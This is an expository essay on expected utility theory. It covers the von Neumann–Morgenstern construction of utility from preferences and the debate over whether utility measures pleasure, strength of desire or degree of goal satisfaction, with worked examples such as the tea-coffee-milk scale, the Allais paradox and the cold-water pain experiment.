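# What utility measures: value, goal satisfaction, and the utility function inside an agent

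## What a utility function is and how it is built from preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard formal theory of choice under uncertainty. Economists and psychologists use it to predict what people will do, and philosophers use it to work out what a rational person would do. Applying it means assigning a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of each option, averaging each option's utilities weighted by the probabilities of its outcomes, and ranking the options by their averages. Writers have long disagreed about what the numbers stand for. Some think they measure pleasure, strength of desire or goodness. Others think they only summarize what a person prefers, and still others use them to mean a quantity that an agent computes when making a choice.

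In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to live on a boat for a year and sail the Caribbean. She puts the chance that the boat is seaworthy at 50%. She assigns a utility of 200 to a year on a sound boat, 20 to a year on a boat with storm damage, and 100 to life as usual in her home town, whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she concludes that she should go.

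The example raises three questions. The first is what the 200 is an amount of. The second is whether the 200 was somewhere in Thoma before she wrote it down, as her blood pressure was, or only describes her from outside. The third is whether she needed to do the sum, since many people decide whether to go to sea without multiplying anything, and some of them presumably decide well.

The earliest answer to the first question was money. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* traces the first formal decision theory to Blaise Pascal, who proposed in his letters to Pierre Fermat that a gambler's stake is worth its expected payout. But a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on has an infinite expected payout, because each possible prize adds fifty cents to the expectation, and yet most people would pay very little for a ticket.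 In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed that extra money brings less satisfaction the more of it a person has. Bernoulli suggested averaging the logarithm of a person's total wealth, which gives the ticket a finite price.

Bernoulli's formula is the same for everybody and covers only money. An obvious fix is to let each person have their own utility function, over outcomes of any kind. But as Buchak points out, it is not clear that people can find their own precise utility function by looking inward. The modern construction therefore starts with which of two things a person would rather have, which is easier to report.

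### Preferences and ordinal scales

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option as at least as good or choiceworthy as another. X ≼ Y means that the agent ranks Y at least as high as X. If Y ≼ X also holds, the agent is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y. If not, the agent strictly prefers Y, written X ≺ Y.

Writers disagree about what a preference is. Many economists identify it with choice behaviour or a disposition to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think of it as a judgement that explains the behaviour. On the behavioural view, a person can compare any two options, because she will choose something if she must. But if preferences are judgements, she may be unable to compare some options. For instance, she may have no opinion on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more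 people to reach the age of sixty.

Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The example comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) gave the construction of utility that most later work builds on. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, such as 1 for milk, 2 for coffee and 3 for tea, or 0, 5 and 1,000. A function that assigns numbers in this way is called an ordinal utility function. It satisfies u(X) ≤ u(Y) exactly when X ≼ Y, meaning that the agent likes Y at least as much as X. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair and her comparisons never run in a circle. The numbers show only the order, as on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where a mineral at 8 will scratch a mineral at 4 without being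 twice as hard.

Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so they can't be used to compare gambles by average utility. An average is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, one gamble gives even odds on two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds on outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5. The second gamble now looks better, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

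### Measuring the gaps with lotteries

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …,

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … = Σₖ pₖ·u(Oₖ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that lotteries could also be used to measure utility (Frank Ramsey had suggested this in 1926). To find out whether the step from milk to coffee is larger for this person than the step from coffee to tea, we can offer her a choice between coffee and a lottery with even odds of tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, that is a reason to place coffee more than halfway from milk to tea.

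Varying the odds of a lottery between tea and milk gives coffee an exact position between them. Suppose she is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of tea and a 0.4 chance of milk. If we set u(milk) = 0 and u(tea) = 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Her indifference means coffee has the same utility, so u(coffee) = 0.6.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary choices. Someone else could start milk at 20 and stretch the scale by 50, using 20 + 50u in place of u. Milk is then at 20, coffee at 50 and tea at 70. The lottery comes to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50, level with coffee, as it should be. Squaring the original numbers is different. It keeps the order of the drinks and spoils the match with the lottery:

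| | u | 20 + 50u | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0.6 | 50 | 0.36 |
| Tea | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Average for the lottery (0.6 tea, 0.4 milk) | 0.6 | 50 | 0.6 |

Squaring the numbers gives the lottery an average of 0.6 and coffee 0.36, although the person does not care which she gets. The plain average of the squared numbers therefore does not match her preferences, but the average of their square roots does.

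The ratios of differences are the same in the first two columns. In both, the step from milk to coffee is one and a half times as large as the step from coffee to tea (0.6/0.4 and 30/20). The ratios of the utilities themselves change with the scale. Tea's utility is 1.67 times coffee's in the first column and 1.4 times in the second, so "she gets 67% more utility from tea" is meaningless. A scale is called cardinal, or interval, when the relative sizes of differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales are familiar examples.

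The scale can also include outcomes that lie beyond its ends. Suppose milk is at 0, tea is at 1, and a person prefers hot chocolate to tea. They would give up a sure cup of tea for a gamble between chocolate and milk only if the chance of chocolate were at least 0.8. Then 1 = 0.8 × u(chocolate), so chocolate is at 1.25.

All of this assumed that she values a lottery at its expected utility, and a sceptic could fairly ask why she should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a representation theorem, which proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some numerical function. The theorem replaces this assumption with conditions on preferences.

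### The four axioms

The usual modern version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has four axioms, fewer than their own list. X, Y and Z stand for any outcomes or lotteries, and {pX, (1−p)Y} is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise.

- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two options: X ≼ Y or Y ≼ X.
- *Transitivity.* If Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X: if X ≼ Y and Y ≼ Z, then X ≼ Z.
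- *Continuity.* If Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y: if X ≼ Y ≼ Z, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that {pZ, (1−p)X} ∼ Y.
- *Independence.* Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone: for any Z and any p above 0 and up to 1, X ≼ Y if and only if {pX, (1−p)Z} ≼ {pY, (1−p)Z}.

A lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. The agent must also treat such a lottery as equal to the simple lottery you get by multiplying the probabilities through. For example, a 0.5 chance of a ticket with a 0.6 chance of tea counts as a 0.3 chance of tea.

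Independence needs both directions of its "if and only if". Suppose someone prefers tea for certain to any lottery with a chance of milk, but is indifferent among all lotteries with a chance of milk, however small or large. Her preferences satisfy the first three axioms and the left-to-right half of Independence, but no utility function fits them. Any function that ranks tea above milk also ranks a 0.9 chance of tea above a 0.1 chance, and she is indifferent between those.

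Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about Completeness, because they thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equally desirable. They noted that a theory without the axiom is possible, but it would represent utility with something like a many-dimensional vector instead of a single number. The usual argument for Transitivity is the money pump. If a person ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, but strictly prefers A to C, a trader can swap her from A to B to C and then charge her a little to get back to A, so she has A again but less money.

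Continuity implies that some probability of death is small enough to accept for the sake of $10. Many people who reject this at first would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

Independence has the most famous counterexample. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1953, and it goes roughly as follows, with a hundred numbered tickets in a draw. In the first choice a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second she can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest in either case. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the shot at $2,500 in the second. Try to find utilities for them. The first choice requires

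u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.66·u($2,400) + 0.01·u($0),

and subtracting the common part leaves 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0). The second choice, after the same subtraction, requires exactly the opposite inequality. So no assignment of numbers works. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such people are making a mistake. On either view they have no utility function of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, and talk of "the utility" they attach to $2,400 has nothing to refer to unless utility is something other than what the theorem supplies.

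### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can form from them. An agent's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M).

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique up to positive linear transformation. If u fits the agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any constant b and any positive a, and no other function does. The choice among these functions is a matter of convenience.

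The proof follows the same steps as the drinks example. We give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Continuity guarantees that for every other outcome O there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between O and a ticket that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We set u(O) equal to that p. We can then take any lottery and replace each prize with the ticket the agent finds equally good. She is indifferent to each replacement by Independence. The resulting compound lottery can end only in the best or worst outcome, so multiplying out the probabilities reduces it to a single ticket. For example, a lottery with a 0.5 chance of coffee, a 0.2 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of milk becomes a ticket with a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5 chance of tea, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Independence also guarantees that the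 agent prefers a larger chance of the better prize, so she prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

On a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1, the utility of coffee is the lowest probability of getting tea, with milk as the alternative, that she would accept in exchange for her coffee.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the uniqueness clause with the history of measuring temperature. When people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, any numbers in the right order could serve as temperatures. Gas thermometers left only the zero and the unit to choose, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. Economists who used preferences alone could likewise only put utilities in order. Adding lotteries left only the zero and the unit of utility to choose, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did not try to fix that zero.

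Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, which suits roulette better than choices where the odds are unknown. In the theorem Leonard Savage published in 1954, the agent instead ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes. Her ranking determines the probability function uniquely, and the utility function except for its zero and unit. The probabilities come from her bets, since a person who would rather stake a given prize on heads than on tails counts as finding heads more likely.

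### What the theorem delivers

The theorem describes preferences. Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries as if she were averaging the values of u, and u compresses an endless list of pairwise comparisons into one number per outcome. The axioms mention only her preferences among lotteries, not pleasure, how good the outcomes are for her or anyone else, or how she arrives at a choice.

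Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated the objection that their argument was circular, since measuring how far coffee lies above milk seems to presuppose that one preference can be stronger than another. They replied that they had assumed only that a person can tell which of two prospects, including lotteries, she prefers, and had derived the comparison of differences from those preferences. They also raised a harder problem, that people might like or dislike gambling itself, and did not claim to have solved it. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that a separate utility of gambling could not be stated at that level without contradiction. The tea drinker's 0.6 may therefore come from how much she enjoys coffee, from a distaste for taking chances, or from both, and the construction doesn't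 separate the two.

If utility is whatever the theorem supplies, coffee has a higher expected utility than the even-odds glass, 0.6 against 0.5, because she prefers it, so the higher number can't explain her preference. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, noted that modern economics could in principle do without the word "utility" and speak only of preferences, though this would be somewhat inconvenient. Using utility to explain a preference requires a claim that the theorem does not contain, for instance that u tracks the strength of her desires.

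The theorem also doesn't require the tea drinker to do any mental arithmetic. She might choose by habit, by a rule of thumb or by elaborate calculation, and the theorem applies to her as long as her preferences have the right pattern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that ordinary people don't measure their utilities exactly and manage their affairs without much clarity. They didn't think this counted against the theory, just as a person's vague sense of warmth doesn't count against measuring temperature with a thermometer.

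The theorem also doesn't provide a way to compare utilities between people. Suppose Ann and Ben rank the drinks in the same way, both with tea at 1 and coffee at 0.6, and there is one tea and one coffee to share between them. Their utilities add up to 1.6 whoever gets the tea. But the unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply all his utilities by ten and still represent his preferences correctly. Giving Ann the tea now yields 1 + 6 = 7, and giving it to Ben yields 0.6 + 10 = 10.6. The total is now higher if Ben gets the tea, although nothing about Ben has changed. Tea could be bliss to Ann and merely the least bad drink to Ben, and their choices among lotteries would not reveal it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated more than once that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. Anyone who wants to add utilities across a population needs a basis for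 comparison from outside the theorem.

### How the word changed its meaning

Calling a summary of preferences "utility" departs from the word's older meaning. In plain English, "utility" means usefulness. The philosopher John Broome traces the word's history from there in *‘Utility’* (1999). Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to one kind of usefulness, "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure", or to prevent their opposites. In this sense a kettle has utility, and the person who drinks the tea gets the benefit. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s with his *Theory of Political Economy*, where he said it perfectly expressed the economic meaning of the term.

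After Jevons, economists came to use "utility" for a person's own good rather than a property of objects. Vilfredo Pareto began a further change, which became general after John Hicks's work of 1939. Economists now explained behaviour by preferences and kept the utility function as a convenient mathematical representation of them. Harsanyi gives two reasons why this approach appealed to economists. It freed them from an outdated psychology in which people pursue only pleasure, and it replaced a quantity known by introspection with one that can often be observed in people's choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then added a stricter version of the new sense, in which the function's expected value must represent preferences among lotteries.

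Economists still use "utility" in its older sense alongside the newer ones. When they judge policies by a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into a single value for society, they normally mean people's wellbeing. In the theory of consumer demand, or of behaviour under risk, they mean numbers that represent preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that this double use has led both economists and philosophers into mistakes, and that anyone who means a person's good should call it her good or her wellbeing.

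## Utility as pleasure, strength of desire or degree of goal satisfaction

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns coffee a utility of 0.6 for the tea drinker but doesn't specify what that number measures. A substantive reading takes utility to measure a quantity that we can define without referring to the representation of preferences. Three such quantities belong to the agent herself: the pleasure an outcome would bring her, the strength of her desire for it, and the degree to which it would satisfy her goals.

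Each candidate needs a cardinal scale, because averages of numbers that only rank outcomes are meaningless, and its averages must match the agent's preferences. Suppose pleasure had a cardinal scale on which tea scored 1, coffee 0.5 and milk 0. The tea drinker prefers a sure coffee to even odds of tea or milk, although both average 0.5. Pleasure would then be measurable, but it would not be her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

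### Pleasure

According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most writers until the early twentieth century took utility to be a psychological quantity, and often identified it with the degree of pleasure and the absence of pain. The oldest objection to identifying utility with pleasure is that people care about things other than their own pleasure. For example, a woman writing her will may care a great deal whether her savings go to a cousin or to a hospital, even though she will be dead when the money arrives and neither outcome will please her then.

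The usual reply is that she enjoys the thought of the hospital while she is alive. But suppose a donor must choose between two outcomes. In the first, the hospital receives her money but she believes it was lost. In the second, the money is lost but she believes the hospital received it. She will forget making the choice. The second outcome would give her more pleasure, but many donors would presumably choose the first. Someone could insist that the donor must get more pleasure from whatever she prefers, but then "pleasure" just means preference, and the claim that utility measures pleasure is no longer substantive.

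Even people who want pleasure can choose options that give them less of it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which economists infer from choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Bentham meant by the word. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though using the one that shocks him has much lower experienced utility.

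To compare the two kinds of utility in people with working memories, one needs a measure of the experienced kind. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined one in 1881, a machine that would trace the height of a person's pleasure on a moving surface, so that the area under the curve gave the quantity of happiness between two moments. Kahneman and his co-authors worked out what would justify taking the area. They start from instant utility, the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, and assume only that one can rank moments and recognise a neutral point, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then impose three axioms on the total utility of an episode:

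- Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

If and only if these conditions hold, moments can be assigned values, with neutral at zero, so that the episode with the larger sum of value over time has the larger total utility. The trade-off between intensity and duration fixes the scale. If one minute at level 8 on a pain meter is exactly as bad as two minutes at level 5, then level 8 has twice the disvalue of level 5, even though 8 is not twice 5. Only the unit is arbitrary, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale also has an arbitrary zero.

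Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) use a course of painful daily injections to illustrate how pain can be added up over time. Anyone who thinks nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two is already adding pain up in this way.

The argument depends mostly on the third axiom, which looks false at first. Whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether one played tennis all morning. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tennis already affects how each minute of the walk feels, so the ratings capture its effect. This requires a lot of the ratings, which must reflect everything about earlier and later moments that bears on how good the present one is. The axioms also imply that the order of moments makes no difference, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well is as good as the same holiday in reverse.

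People's actual choices depart from this standard even in simple cases. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students at the University of California put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at about 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand went through the same 60 seconds and then stayed in for another 30 while the experimenters secretly let the water warm by about one degree. Most students still found this unpleasant, but less so. The order of the trials varied between students. The students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14 during each trial, and their average ratings after 60 seconds were almost the same, 8.44 and 8.34. They expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

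Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. If they had been minimising pain, all of them would have chosen the short one, since the long trial contains the same discomfort plus another half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more in that half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and five of them chose it. A second run omitted the dial, in case constant reporting had drawn attention to the ending, and 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

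The students seem to have picked the trial they remembered as less bad. In this and related experiments, the average of the worst moment and the last moment predicts fairly well how people later rate an unpleasant episode, and its duration adds little. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the small effect of duration to inattention, because most of the students could say which trial had lasted longer. The majority was narrow, since six of the 32 thought the long trial was shorter and nine reported no difference.

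Doctors can exploit the same effect. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients described in the 1997 paper, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half, who rated the whole procedure as less bad. The researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to come back. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should do this, given that it causes more pain but leaves patients with a better opinion of the procedure.

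Someone who reads utility as pleasure can reply that the students in the cold-water experiment were trying to avoid pain and misjudged which trial had less of it, so their choices followed the pleasure they predicted. That seems a fair description of the students. But it means that a number inferred from choices need not measure the pleasure people get, and it doesn't explain the choice of the donor, who made no mistake about her feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin meant their analysis for cases where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as a relevant standard, and they didn't claim that pleasure and pain govern everything people do. They called their findings illustrative because the experiments covered only a narrow range of situations.

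### Strength of desire

The donor wants the hospital to have the money more than she wants to feel good about it. If utility measures strength of desire, her case is ordinary, because people can desire things that will never affect how they feel.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that suits this reading in *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965. He treated acts, states of the world and outcomes alike as propositions, as Thoma explains, so that "I live on a boat" and "the boat is seaworthy" are the same kind of thing. Each proposition has a desirability. Where a proposition could come true in several ways, its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For two incompatible propositions A and B, Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives the rule as

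Des(A or B) = Des(A)·P(A | A or B) + Des(B)·P(B | A or B),

where P(A | A or B) is the probability of A given that one of the two is true.

Suppose a friend promises to bring the tea drinker either tea, which she values at 1, or coffee, which she values at 0.6. If she thinks tea is three times as likely as coffee, the desirability of "my friend brings a hot drink" is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Then she hears that the shop is almost out of tea, and now thinks coffee is three times as likely as tea. The desirability falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, although she likes each drink as much as before. Jeffrey's desirability is also called "news value" because it measures how good it would be to learn that something is true, in this case that a hot drink is coming.

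The averaging rule connects expected utility to strength of desire. In the sailing example from Thoma's chapter, the boat had a 50% chance of being seaworthy, and living on it had an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. The 200 is the desirability of her living on the boat and its being seaworthy, and the 20 is the desirability of her living on it and its not being seaworthy. If moving aboard has no bearing on how likely the boat is to be seaworthy, then 0.5 is also the probability that it is seaworthy given that she moves aboard. The sum is then Jeffrey's average for the proposition "I live on the boat", so the expected utility of living on the boat is its desirability, or how strongly she desires to do it. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz remarks that the rule to maximise expected utility then amounts to the "seemingly innocuous" claim that rational agents choose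 an act they desire to perform at least as strongly as any alternative.

It is less innocuous when an act is a sign of something that it doesn't cause. Suppose a patient is wondering whether to skip a check-up, and healthy people skip check-ups far more often than sick people do. Her desirabilities are these:

| | She is healthy | She is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check-up | 10 | 0 |
| Goes to the check-up | 9 | 5 |

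If she skips the check-up, the chance that she is healthy is 0.9, and if she goes it is 0.3. "I skip the check-up" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and "I go" has 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2. Yet staying at home doesn't make her healthier. If we give her the same chance of being healthy whatever she does, say 0.5, skipping comes to 5 and going to 7. Learning that she was skipping the check-up would be good news, but that is a poor reason to skip it. One reply on Jeffrey's behalf is that the patient already knows how she feels, and once she has taken that into account, she learns nothing more about her health from her decision.

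The rule also implies that once a person is certain of something, it is no more desirable to her than a triviality. "I get tea or I don't" is true whatever happens. If the tea drinker is certain that she will get tea, the desirability of this triviality is Des(tea) × 1 + Des(no tea) × 0, which is just Des(tea). That makes sense for news, and also for desire if people can only desire what they don't yet have for sure. It would be a strange claim about pleasure, since she may be about to enjoy the tea enormously.

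### Comparing steps instead of gambles

So far the desirabilities have come from the lottery method. If strength of desire is a real quantity, there should be a way to measure it without gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the mathematician Franz Alt with constructing cardinal utility without lotteries in 1936, eight years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. The natural way to avoid lotteries is to ask people to compare differences, such as whether the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea.

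With only three drinks, the answer gives an inequality. If milk is at 0, tea is at 1 and the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea, coffee is above 0.5. With more drinks, the person can place coffee more precisely. She first looks for a drink that is exactly as far above milk as it is below tea, and puts it at 0.5. Then she looks for one halfway between that drink and tea, and puts it at 0.75. If coffee falls between these two new drinks, she halves the gap between them. After ten halvings, she knows coffee's position to within a thousandth of the scale.

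For this to work in general, her comparisons of steps must meet conditions much like the axioms on preferences. She has to be able to compare any two steps, and her comparisons must be transitive. Reversing two steps must reverse their order. Steps must also add up: if A to B is at least as large as A′ to B′, and B to C is at least as large as B′ to C′, then A to C must be at least as large as A′ to C′. Finally, there must be enough outcomes to copy any step inside a larger one, and enough copies of even a small step must eventually cover a large one. Under these conditions there is a function u such that

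u(B) − u(A) ≥ u(D) − u(C) exactly when the step from A to B is at least as large as the step from C to D.

The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so the scale is cardinal.

However, the method requires judgements that are harder to make than preferences. A person can report a preference by imagining a choice. To compare two steps, she has to hold four outcomes in mind (or three, if the steps share one) and judge which improvement is larger, although nobody is offering her either one. Difference measurement starts from these judgements, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had avoided. It seems doubtful that anyone can do ten halvings by introspection, and a person who responds each time may be making up some of the answers.

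We could try to infer the comparisons from her choices. Give her one milk and one coffee, and let her upgrade either the milk to coffee or the coffee to tea, so that she ends up with either two coffees or a milk and a tea. If the value of a pair of drinks is the sum of their separate values, she picks the two coffees exactly when the step from milk to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea. But she may like variety, or two coffees may keep her awake. Her choice shows which step is larger only if the drinks don't affect each other's value, and to check that, we again have to ask what she wants and how much.

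If the method can be made to work, it separates strength of desire from attitude to risk, whereas choices between lotteries reflect both. Suppose the tea drinker's reports about steps put coffee at 0.5, but she won't give up a coffee for less than a 0.6 chance of tea. The difference could reflect a dislike of gambling. Economists usually explain caution about money by assuming instead that each extra pound adds less utility. In Schwarz's example, a person prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000. Utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for £0, £100 and £1,000 account for this, since the gamble's expected utility is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the utility of the certain £100 is 1. But Schwarz objects that how fast money loses its value has no obvious connection to risk. Someone could value each extra pound equally and still dislike gambling, or value each extra pound less and still enjoy it.

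If utility is strength of desire, the description of the outcomes may leave out some of the things a person desires. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat to give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but she would most like to toss a coin for it. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preferences, because the utility of the coin toss is the average of the other two, and an average can't be higher than both.

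The mother wants to be fair, which is not irrational. Once the outcomes include whether she gave out the treat fairly, "Ben gets it after a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "Ben gets it because she picked him", and the problem disappears. Thoma reports the worry that anyone free to redescribe outcomes at will can make any preferences fit the theory, even circular ones. Reading utility as strength of desire limits this somewhat, because a new description is then legitimate only if it mentions something the mother cares about. Whether she cares about fairness is a fact about her that other evidence besides this choice can bear on, such as how she divides a cake.

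### Goals that one meets or misses

Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that affective desires, which he relates to pleasure and displeasure, are quite distinct from the goal states with which many philosophers conflate them. Desires vary in strength, while a goal, in the plainest sense, is something a person either meets or misses, and this difference matters a great deal for measuring utility.

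Suppose someone's goal is to be at a wedding by noon. The goal divides outcomes into successes and failures and ranks nothing within either group, so arriving at 12:05 is no better than arriving at four, when everyone has gone home. The goal also doesn't help her choose between competing goals. If she has promised to finish a report that morning and has time for only one, each option meets one goal and misses the other. If she is instead comparing a 90% chance of finishing the report with a 60% chance of reaching the wedding on time, she can't work out from the goals alone how much either chance is worth. With a single goal, she could add a rule, such as making success as likely as possible. That amounts to giving success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and it still treats 12:05 and four o'clock alike.

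Degrees of satisfaction fill these gaps. Doing both might count as 1, only the report as 0.7, only the wedding as 0.6, and neither as 0. She can then compare a plan that guarantees only the report, at 0.7, with a reckless plan that has a 65% chance of achieving both and otherwise achieves neither, for an expected satisfaction of 0.65. Being five minutes late could count as 0.55, and being four hours late as 0.05.

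The degrees of goal satisfaction have to reflect how much partial success is worth to her. Counting the goals she meets would put the report and the wedding at 0.5 each, as if they mattered equally. Measuring how much of a task is complete doesn't work either, because a bridge that reaches 90% of the way across a river carries no traffic. So a person who wanted to use goals instead of utilities seems to need utilities to set the degrees.

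### Uncertain targets

All-or-nothing goals can still give degrees of utility if the agent is unsure what counts as success. The utility of an outcome can then be the probability that it is good enough. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) and *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) develop this idea. A government contractor often has an exact specification to satisfy, but a commercial firm has to guess what its customers require, and a person who wants to "be successful" rarely knows how much money, leisure and so on it would take.

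Suppose the target is 10 with probability 0.5, 20 with probability 0.3 and 30 with probability 0.2. A payoff succeeds if it is at least as high as the target.

| Payoff | Targets it would meet | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 or 20 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| 30 | any | 1 |

Now compare a sure 20 with an even gamble on 10 or 30. The sure 20 meets the target with probability 0.8. The gamble meets it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Both have an average payoff of 20, and the agent should take the sure thing. In general, for an option with an uncertain payoff X and a target T,

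P(X ≥ T) = Σₓ P(T ≤ x)·P(X = x),

which is the formula for expected utility with u(x) = P(T ≤ x).

The agent in the example is cautious because low targets are the most likely, so most of the chance of success comes from the first 10. If we swap the probabilities of 10 and 30, the utilities become 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The gamble now succeeds with probability 0.6 and the sure 20 with probability 0.5, so she should gamble. If her target is most likely to be close to what she already has, she will avoid risks among gains and take them among losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in people in 1979.

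The model also explains where the cardinal scale comes from. Judging whether a payoff meets a target takes only an ordinal comparison, to see whether the payoff is at least as high as the target. The sizes of the steps in utility come from probabilities. The step from 10 to 20 is 0.3 because that is the probability that 20 would be enough and 10 would not. Castagnoli and Li Calzi observe that, for an agent like this, differences in utility measure strength of belief.

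All of this assumes that the target is statistically independent of the payoffs, so the agent learns nothing about how high the target is from what an option has paid. Bordley and LiCalzi use inflation to show how this assumption can fail. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and an investor needs a return of 8% if inflation is high and 4% if it is low. One fund pays 8% when inflation is high and 4% when it is low, so it always meets her target. Another pays 4% when inflation is high and 8% when it is low, so it meets her target half the time. Yet each fund is an even gamble on 4% or 8%, so any utility function over returns gives them the same expected utility. With u(4%) = 0.5 and u(8%) = 1, for example, that is 0.75.

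One can sometimes restore independence by redescribing the payoffs, here by subtracting inflation, or by setting a separate target for each state of the world. Independence can also fail because a person's standards change with her prospects, as when someone with a promising job offer starts to expect more. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats choosing by the probability of beating a benchmark as the general procedure, and expected utility as the special case in which the benchmark is independent of the options.

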